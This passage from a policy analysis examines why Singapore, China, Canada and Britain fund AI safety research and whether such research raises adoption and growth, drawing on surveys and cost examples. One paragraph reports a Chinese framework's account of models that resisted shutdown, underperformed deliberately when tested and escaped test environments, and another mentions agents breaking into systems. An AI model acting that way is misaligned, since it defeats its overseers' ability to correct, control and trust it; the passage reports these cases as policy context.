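He Ting Ru, a member of parliament, asked how the government would divide the money. The ministry answered that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations", because it wanted to be able to respond to new opportunities (MDDI, 2026). That is a good reason to change the budget during the five years, but it doesn't explain why the ministry couldn't publish its current plan and revise it later. Singapore also has more to lose from secrecy than most countries because it promotes itself as trustworthy.

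Teo has national security reasons as well as commercial ones, but they are about keeping essential services running rather than winning a military race. In May 2026 she listed AI-assisted cyberattacks on banks, hospitals and telecommunications among her main concerns, and said experts were also worried about loss of control. She also feared Singapore's dependence on systems that it doesn't control and can't fully inspect.

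### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting of scientists, developers and officials that produced the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of research priorities. Its three parts covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which added a fourth part on preparing society for the failures and misuse that the other measures don't prevent. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and the British AISI, all in a personal capacity.

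Casper and Mindermann point out that Boeing and Airbus share safety information even though they compete for every order, because some safety knowledge gives neither company much of an edge. They add that a few well-known accidents can make people everywhere uneasy about a technology. After a plane crash, some passengers avoid flying altogether, whichever company built the plane.

This reasoning is in tension with Teo's. Singapore loses business if an accident in another country frightens customers away from AI in general, so it should want its rivals to be safe. But it gains if customers avoid only the country where the accident happened. Either could happen, depending on the scale of the accident. A biased lending system in one city might lead a bank to turn to Singapore instead, while a disaster that shut down hospitals could make customers wary of AI everywhere. The case for sharing research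 is therefore strongest for the gravest risks.

The contributors agreed that uncertainty about safety was already holding back adoption, particularly of agents, but that claim needs evidence from users as well as scientists. They also conceded that better methods alone won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Many recent incidents, Casper and Mindermann write, "have been preventable with existing methods". A government that funds a new safeguard may therefore get little for its money if companies have no reason to install it.

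### China: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word *ānquán* (安全) can mean either safety or security. It appears in both "food safety" and "national security", so readers have to judge the meaning from context. The cover of China's main guidance on AI, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), uses "safety" for *ānquán* in the English title and "security" in the full name of the committee that wrote it, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* used both words together, in the phrase "safety and security risks".

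Chinese uses the same word for safety and security, so the British argument over renaming AISI would be hard to have there. The institute's name would not have changed, and no one could have cited it as a sign that safety was being dropped for security. Using one word may also make it easier for officials to treat accidents and attacks as parts of one problem, but it makes it harder to tell which of them a policy is meant to prevent.

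In official use, *ānquán* also covers political and social stability. A Chinese standard for generative AI lists more than 30 safety risks. Some are familiar abroad, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal information. But CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, notes that it also contains guidelines on how models should answer questions about China's political system and history.

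Predictable behaviour is a limited goal, because a chatbot that never discusses a censored event may be doing exactly what its designers intended. Developers can use the same training to make a model refuse requests for weapon recipes or questions about history. Better alignment methods will make either refusal more dependable, and whether that is good for the public depends on who chose the rule.

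TC260 wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and has issued a new version every September since 2024. It released the third on 14 September 2026 at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's guiding aim is AI that is "secure and controllable" (*ānquán kěkòng*). The committee calls innovation and development its first priority and says development and *ānquán* deserve equal weight.

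TC260 writes that deep learning is so complex and opaque that its output can be hard to predict, and that errors are then hard to fix or to trace to whoever was responsible. The American AI Action Plan began from the same fact. The committee also describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI may come to improve itself in ways that people cannot foresee or control, which was the subject of AISI's letter to Burnham two months later.

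*Ānquán* also covers supply chains. TC260's list of risks that come from AI technology itself includes the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. English speakers would treat this as a matter of trade or industrial policy, and few would include it in a document about AI safety.

The top risks on the list have changed with the technology. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the second version about the abuse of open models and loss of control. The third version has separate sections on agents and robots. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said on state television that mistakes by such systems now affect the physical world as well as computers (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

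The framework is voluntary. Wen said regulators could still use it as a yardstick and that firms which follow it would earn their users' trust, a small Chinese version of the trust argument. Binding rules may not work much better. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of the final generative AI standard, expresses doubt that officials can enforce the stricter measures, given "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers and how quickly they release new models.

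Wen also answered the worry that safety rules slow innovation. Wen argued that officials can demand strict safeguards where the risk is high and relax them where it is low, and added that an innovation that does serious damage is not much of a success. Matching safeguards to risk is sensible, but it assumes that officials can tell high risks from low ones in advance, which is difficult with systems whose behaviour is hard to foresee.

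The framework contains guidance for developers and users but does not set a research budget, so it is poor evidence of how much China spends. It is better evidence of what Chinese experts think the problems are. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab also contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Their participation suggests that scientists in China and the West can agree on much of the research even where their governments disagree about its purpose.

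### The same research for different reasons

Three reasons recur that don't involve military strength. Canadian and Singaporean ministers say that trust helps AI spread, and Wen, an academic rather than an official, made a similar point about individual Chinese firms. All three governments want to protect the public from ordinary harms such as fraud, bias and leaks of personal data. They also want people to remain in control of the technology.

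All three governments still include national security in their reasons. For Canada and Singapore it is a supporting argument about cyberattacks and essential services, while in China the word for the whole subject includes national security in its meaning. The three cases show that a government can fund the research without a military rationale and without making security the main reason, but not that it would do so if it saw no threat to national security.

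| Programme | Published sum | Roughly, in pounds | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's research programme at CIFAR | C$27 million | £14 million | Interpretability, alignment, privacy, misinformation, social science |
| Expansion of the Canadian institute | C$50 million | £26 million | Tracking risks, technical research, testing models |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | £29 million | Privacy and data sharing, later AI testing |
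| Singapore's national research plan | Over S$1 billion | Over £580 million | All public AI research, with an undisclosed share for responsible AI |

The core of the research is similar to what Britain and the US fund. Bengio's project on the hidden reasons for a model's decisions addresses nearly the same question as DARPA's first interpretability challenge, and a good answer would be useful to both banks and air forces. The programmes differ more outside that core. Canada pays social scientists, and Singapore tests for biased and culturally insensitive answers, which is work that Kyle told AISI not to focus on. DARPA asks how to limit the damage from poisoned training data and how to let a system keep learning in the field.

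The reasons probably influence these choices. A government that wants the public to trust AI will favour research on failures people are likely to encounter, such as a chatbot that works badly in Malay or reveals a patient's address. One that fears a catastrophe has more reason to study failures nobody has seen yet. Canada's programme began with known risks. Its largest early contribution to research on systems that might escape human control came through a fund Britain had set up partly for national security reasons.

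## Does safety research lead to more use of AI and more growth?

When it launched the Alignment Project, the UK government said that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption - trust". For alignment research to bring growth in this way, it has to make AI systems more dependable, people have to respond by trusting and using them more, and the extra use has to raise output. If any of these effects is weak, the research will bring little growth, though it may still be worth funding for security reasons.

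The effect needn't be large to justify the fund. By the figures MPs used when assessing the 2026 Budget, 1.3% of British output is about £38 billion a year. The fund has £27 million, so it would pay for itself if it raised output by a thousandth of one per cent for a single year. That effect would be too small to detect statistically, so the trust argument is hard to test even though it requires so little growth. But training courses and other practical help would face the same low threshold, so ministers still need evidence that distrust keeps people from using AI.

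### Does research make AI more dependable?

Developers can improve particular kinds of reliability when they try, as they apparently did with models' estimates of their own chances of success. But Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability rose only slightly. A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor at some tasks, as GPT-6 Astra was at safety research.

The public programmes have produced few results that a customer would notice, and it is too early to tell whether AI Forge and the Alignment Project will make products more dependable.

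The research also has to address the failures customers worry about. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the British technology department (DSIT), includes interviews with 100 businesses about using AI safely. Large firms tended to worry most about data security, and smaller ones about wrong answers. Research on adversarial robustness is relevant to data security, and research on reliability is relevant to wrong answers. Alignment research in the narrow sense helps less with either problem.

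Even a real improvement won't change customers' minds unless they can see it. Nonnecke, in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, compares the American plans for evaluating AI to the FDA's approval of medicines. Patients can't test a pill themselves, but they can rely on a regulator that has examined the trials and can keep a bad drug off the market. No American agency has a comparable legal power over AI models yet, and US CAISI has stopped publishing findings on particular systems. A hospital that wants to know whether this year's model is more dependable than last year's mostly has to rely on the developer's claims.

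### Why firms say they don't use AI

The British government had already gathered evidence on the second link when it made its claim. Between February and May 2025, interviewers working for DSIT telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees. They asked those not using AI what, if anything, prevented them from adopting it, and asked those already using it what had held them back. DSIT published the results in 2026.

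The most common answer, given by 71%, was that the firm had not identified a use for AI. Sixty percent said they lacked the skills or knowledge, 28% found the regulation unclear, 23% thought the cost too high and 22% had ethical concerns.

DSIT also reported that ethical concerns were the most significant barrier, but this supports the trust argument less than it seems to, because interviewers asked firms only about the significance of barriers they had named. Of the 22% of firms with ethical concerns, 80% called them significant, which is about 18% of all firms. Of the 71% with no use for AI, 62% called that significant, or about 44% of all firms. The ethical concerns were also often about job losses or biased hiring. More dependable AI wouldn't reassure a small construction firm that fears AI will replace one of its staff.

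The survey doesn't show how much distrust matters, because none of the answers DSIT lists was that AI is unreliable or untrustworthy. In follow-up interviews, most businesses had some worries about trust but said these had not stopped or delayed their adoption of AI. There were a few exceptions. A transport firm tried cameras meant to detect people and moving objects around its trucks, found them unreliable, and did not install more. Another firm postponed buying a tool until it became reliable enough to justify the price.

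American firms gave similar answers. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 replied to an extended version between November 2025 and February 2026. Among North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months, 63% told the Bureau that AI did not apply to their business, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. The state is similar to the rest of the country in how many firms use AI or plan to, so its firms' reasons are probably fairly typical.

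| Survey | Who answered | Most common obstacle | Answers closest to distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, early 2025 | 3,500 UK firms with 5 or more staff | No use identified (71%) | Ethical concerns (22%) |
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | North Carolina firms not planning to use AI | Not applicable to the business (63%) | Privacy or security (22%), technology not mature enough (13%) |

The American figures are more compatible with the trust argument than the 63% suggests. Between 22% and 35% of firms with no plans to use AI named privacy, security or immature technology as a reason. The exact share is unclear because firms could give several reasons. Firms with no plans made up 56% of all firms in North Carolina, so those with these worries were 12% to 20% of the total. Only 19% of the state's firms were using AI at the time. If research removed those worries and the firms had no other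 objections, use could roughly double. That is an upper limit, because many of these firms probably also thought AI irrelevant, and privacy depends at least as much on ordinary data protection as on how a model behaves.

Firms that say they have no use for AI may sometimes mean that they don't trust it. A pharmacy might use an assistant that never confused two drugs, but not one that did so once a week. When DSIT's interviewers asked firms with no plans to use AI what would make it more appealing, one replied, "We would need more confidence in its reliability and accuracy." Others had never seen AI do anything relevant. A retailer found it hard to picture a real application in a shop, and several firms wanted to see a similar business use AI successfully first.

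Very small firms may be more wary. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports on a survey of 1,320 British micro and small businesses in which trust, cost and skills were the three main obstacles. Together, the surveys are evidence that trust is a barrier, but not that it is one of the largest.

### Use has grown anyway

More than a billion people now use AI, though nobody has solved alignment. Among British businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, according to Britain's statistics office, the ONS. When the ONS asked these businesses what had prevented or delayed their use of AI in the previous three months, 41% reported no barriers. Lack of expertise was one of the most common answers among the rest.

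The US figures offer a rough test of whether bad news about AI puts firms off using it. About 18% of American firms used AI in April 2026, according to Bonney and colleagues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports from the same Census survey that the share had reached 25.0% by late in the year, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. In those same months, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on government websites. Use might have grown even faster without the incidents, and many small firms may never have heard of them. But if fear of misbehaving AI strongly discouraged firms from using it, it would be surprising for adoption to beat expectations during this period.

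(The level of adoption depends heavily on whom one asks. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three American surveys and found that their rates differed, and the ONS cites one of senior executives in which 78% of American firms and 71% of British ones used AI. The trend within a single survey is more informative than any one number.)

People can also use AI while distrusting it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use it every week despite worries about privacy and trust. Some of the distrust is of AI companies. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the AI giants, and Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America that also found distrust of technology executives. Making a model better at following instructions gives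 no reassurance to someone who expects the company behind it to misuse their medical records.

People may even come to trust AI by using it. According to Scribner's *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (2026), specific uses of AI make sceptics trust the technology more. If trust usually comes after use, the government could build it by helping a nervous firm through its first useful project, as the Center for Data Innovation's proposed AI Solutions Institute would have done.

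The government's best reply is that these figures mostly cover easy uses. Only 10% of the British firms using AI told the ONS that they used it extensively. Among American firms using AI, 57% had it in three or fewer parts of the business, most often sales and marketing. A clumsy sentence in an advertisement does little harm, and somebody will probably read it before it goes out. In DSIT's survey, 84% of firms using AI said that people gave its output at least some input or checking. Only 7% of them used agents, which act on their own, and firms reported significant barriers to agents more often than to any other kind of AI. DSIT's figures date from early 2025 and agents have spread since, but it makes sense that firms adopted AI first where its mistakes would do little harm. Dependability would therefore matter most for the uses they haven't adopted yet.

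### When a failure costs £10,000

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers and saves £50 of staff time on each task, while a failure, such as a payment to a fraudster, costs £10,000. If the agent fails in a share *p* of its tasks, the company's average gain per task is

£50 − *p* × £10,000

The agent pays for itself only if *p* is below 0.5%, or one failure in 200 tasks. Even an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would lose the company £50 a task on average.

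The company doesn't know *p*, so it runs tests. By the 3/*n* rule, it needs 600 tests with no failures to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.5%.

That standard protects the company but also rejects some good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would earn £40 a task, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 600 tests without a failure. Allowing one failure in about 950 tests would give the same 95% confidence and raise the agent's chance of passing to about 75%. Dependable systems can therefore go unused because proving their dependability takes so many tests. Research on estimating rare failures with fewer tests, like Bei Jiang's project at the University of Alberta, could increase adoption without making any AI system better.

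Many companies check the agent's work instead. If a check costs £20 a task and catches 90% of failures before they do damage, the figures change.

| Failure rate | Average gain per task, unchecked | Average gain per task, checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £40 | £29 |
| 0.5% | £0 | £25 |
| 1% | −£50 | £20 |
| 3% | −£250 | £0 |

The company can profitably use an agent that fails 1% of the time if it checks the agent's work. This helps explain how use could grow so much while AI remained unpredictable. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% lets the company drop the checks and doubles its gain from £20 to £40 a task, but it would be counted as an AI user in a survey both before and after. The growth that ministers hope for could therefore come largely from existing users who no longer need to watch the AI so closely, and nearly all of that growth would be missing from adoption figures.

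Test results apply only to conditions like those the company tested. Suppose the company tested the agent on ordinary invoices, where the agent fails 0.1% of the time. If 5% of real invoices are in an unfamiliar format, where it fails 10% of the time, the overall failure rate is about 0.6%, and the unchecked agent loses £9.50 a task despite having passed its tests. Mathematical proofs like those ARIA is paying for would help only with requirements that someone can state exactly.

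The example supports the government's argument because failures are expensive. If a failure cost £100, the agent would be worth using even if it failed 40% of the time, and safety research would hardly affect the decision. If a failure cost £10 million, the break-even failure rate would be one in 200,000, and the company would need 600,000 tests without a failure to show that the agent met it. Hospitals and power grids have more decisions with such expensive failures than marketing departments do, so ministers should expect any growth from safety research to appear there first.

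### Does more use bring more output?

The third link has the most data and the most confusing results. In DSIT's survey, 75% of the firms using AI said it had made their workforce more productive, but 77% had seen no change in revenue and only 12% an increase. When asked separately how much their employees' productivity had changed, only 56% reported any gain. These are the firms' own estimates, and many of the firms interviewed had no formal way of measuring the effect.

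Larger companies have also struggled to turn AI into profit. In McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% over the past year, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. There is no sign of a surge in productivity, though growth might have been even slower without AI.

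The evidence on whether AI saves workers time conflicts. Fortune (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that employees at companies with its business accounts save nearly an hour a day. OpenAI sells those accounts, so it has an interest in reporting that they save time. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites a report by the workplace analytics firm ActivTrak that people who use AI at work spend 90 minutes more a day working than those who don't. Both could be true if people fill the time they save with more work, or if the busiest people are the most eager to try AI.

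Even saving each user an hour a day would do little for a whole economy while so few people use AI heavily. In DSIT's survey, 16% of firms used AI, and on average 30% of their staff did. If those shares held across the workforce, about 5% of workers would use AI, and saving each of them an hour of an eight-hour day would free 0.6% of the country's working time. The true figure is higher, because large firms use AI more and use has grown since the survey. Still, the estimate is consistent with Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026), which attributes the muted effect on American productivity to low usage and recommends watching how deeply firms use AI.

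Firms that use AI more widely seem to perform better. In DSIT's survey, 19% of the firms where more than half the staff used AI reported higher revenue, compared with 10% of the others. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that American firms that had integrated AI more broadly performed better commercially. But the ONS points out that firms with stronger management are more likely to adopt AI, so good management probably explains some of the difference in performance.

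Gains may also take time. The management scholar Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that when a firm changes one part of a system, the other parts have to keep pace or things "come unglued". A company whose AI agent approves invoices in seconds gains little if the finance department still pays them once a month, and better alignment won't change that schedule.

For now, much of AI's visible contribution to growth comes from the spending to build it. Lichtenberg reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that annual American investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP, and concludes that AI looks more like a boom in capital spending than a productivity revolution. That spending raises GDP whether or not customers trust the product. But it will be hard to sustain if customers never find enough profitable uses for AI, and dependability could then matter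 a great deal to investors.

### Does worrying about safety slow growth?

JD Vance's complaint in Paris about "hand-wringing" over safety reflects the opposite view, that caution slows growth. On this view, precautions delay products that would make people richer, and safety research gives regulators reasons to demand more precautions.

Delaying a new model for testing can cost a company money. Suppose the company with the payment agent is waiting for a model that would handle 1,000 tasks a day and gain £40 on each. If the model is sound, a 30-day delay costs the company £1.2 million. But if the model has a hidden fault that raises its failure rate to 1%, it would lose £50,000 a day, and the company might take 180 days to notice. Testing that reliably found the fault would then save £9 million. The delay saves money on average if the chance of such a fault is above about 12%. Below that,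 Vance is right about this company, as long as the failures harm nobody else.

Research can improve that trade-off. A method that finds the same fault in three days instead of 30 cuts the cost of waiting by 90%, which makes the test worthwhile even if the chance of a fault is little more than 1%. Vance's objection applies much more to rules and delays than to research that makes safety checks faster.

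The surveys also give his view only limited support. Of the firms DSIT surveyed, 28% said unclear or uncertain regulation had held them back, and nearly three quarters of those called it a significant barrier. More firms named this problem than named cost. But objecting to unclear rules is different from objecting to strict ones, and in the interviews businesses asked for clearer regulation and industry standards. An architecture practice wanted to know who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building's design. A law that settled liability might make the practice more willing to use AI.

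However, some of the firms DSIT interviewed said media reports of hacking or unreliable AI had put them off using it. This gives some support to the worry that ministers' warnings hold back the growth they want, so safety work may not always help growth in the short run.

### What growth does to the research

The trust argument may also influence which research governments fund. The Alignment Project's announcement promised "market incentives" as well as grants. Private investors usually want their money back within a few years, so they will prefer a tool that catches invoice errors to a theory of when a model might hide its aims.

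Suppose a funder can support one of two projects, each costing 30. One is an invoice tool worth 100 to society, including 60 to the firm that builds it. The other is a theory worth 80 to society, but only 5 to any firm. A funder that ranks projects by their economic benefit chooses the tool. But the firm would have built the tool anyway, since it gains 60 for a cost of 30, so the grant adds nothing. No firm would spend 30 on the theory to gain 5, so funding it would have added a net 50. A funder with a growth target therefore tends to pay for work that firms would do anyway, unless it also asks what would happen without the grant.

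The British programmes have mostly resisted this pressure so far. The Alignment Project paid for Energy Conserving Descent and for Ben Van Roy's model of catastrophic misalignment, neither of which is close to becoming a product. ARIA cancelled its competition to train AI after concluding that companies would do the work anyway. A funder in the example ought to ask whether the same is true of the work it supports. The pressure is easier to see in AI Forge, where DARPA promises faster adoption by industry and awards last at most a year. Such short awards suit a team with a nearly finished tool better than one with a difficult theory.

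A practical defence of the growth argument is that it helps safety research get funding. A finance ministry has to compare that research with roads and hospitals, and it understands a promise of higher output. Scientists who care mainly about loss of control may gain more from a large fund that includes some commercial projects than from a small one devoted entirely to that problem.

But the promise also gives the ministry a misleading way to judge the research, because adoption figures don't measure whether anyone has become better at predicting what an AI system will do. Officials could conclude that the research was unnecessary if use keeps rising while alignment remains unsolved, as has happened since 2023, or that it failed if use stalls because firms lack skills.
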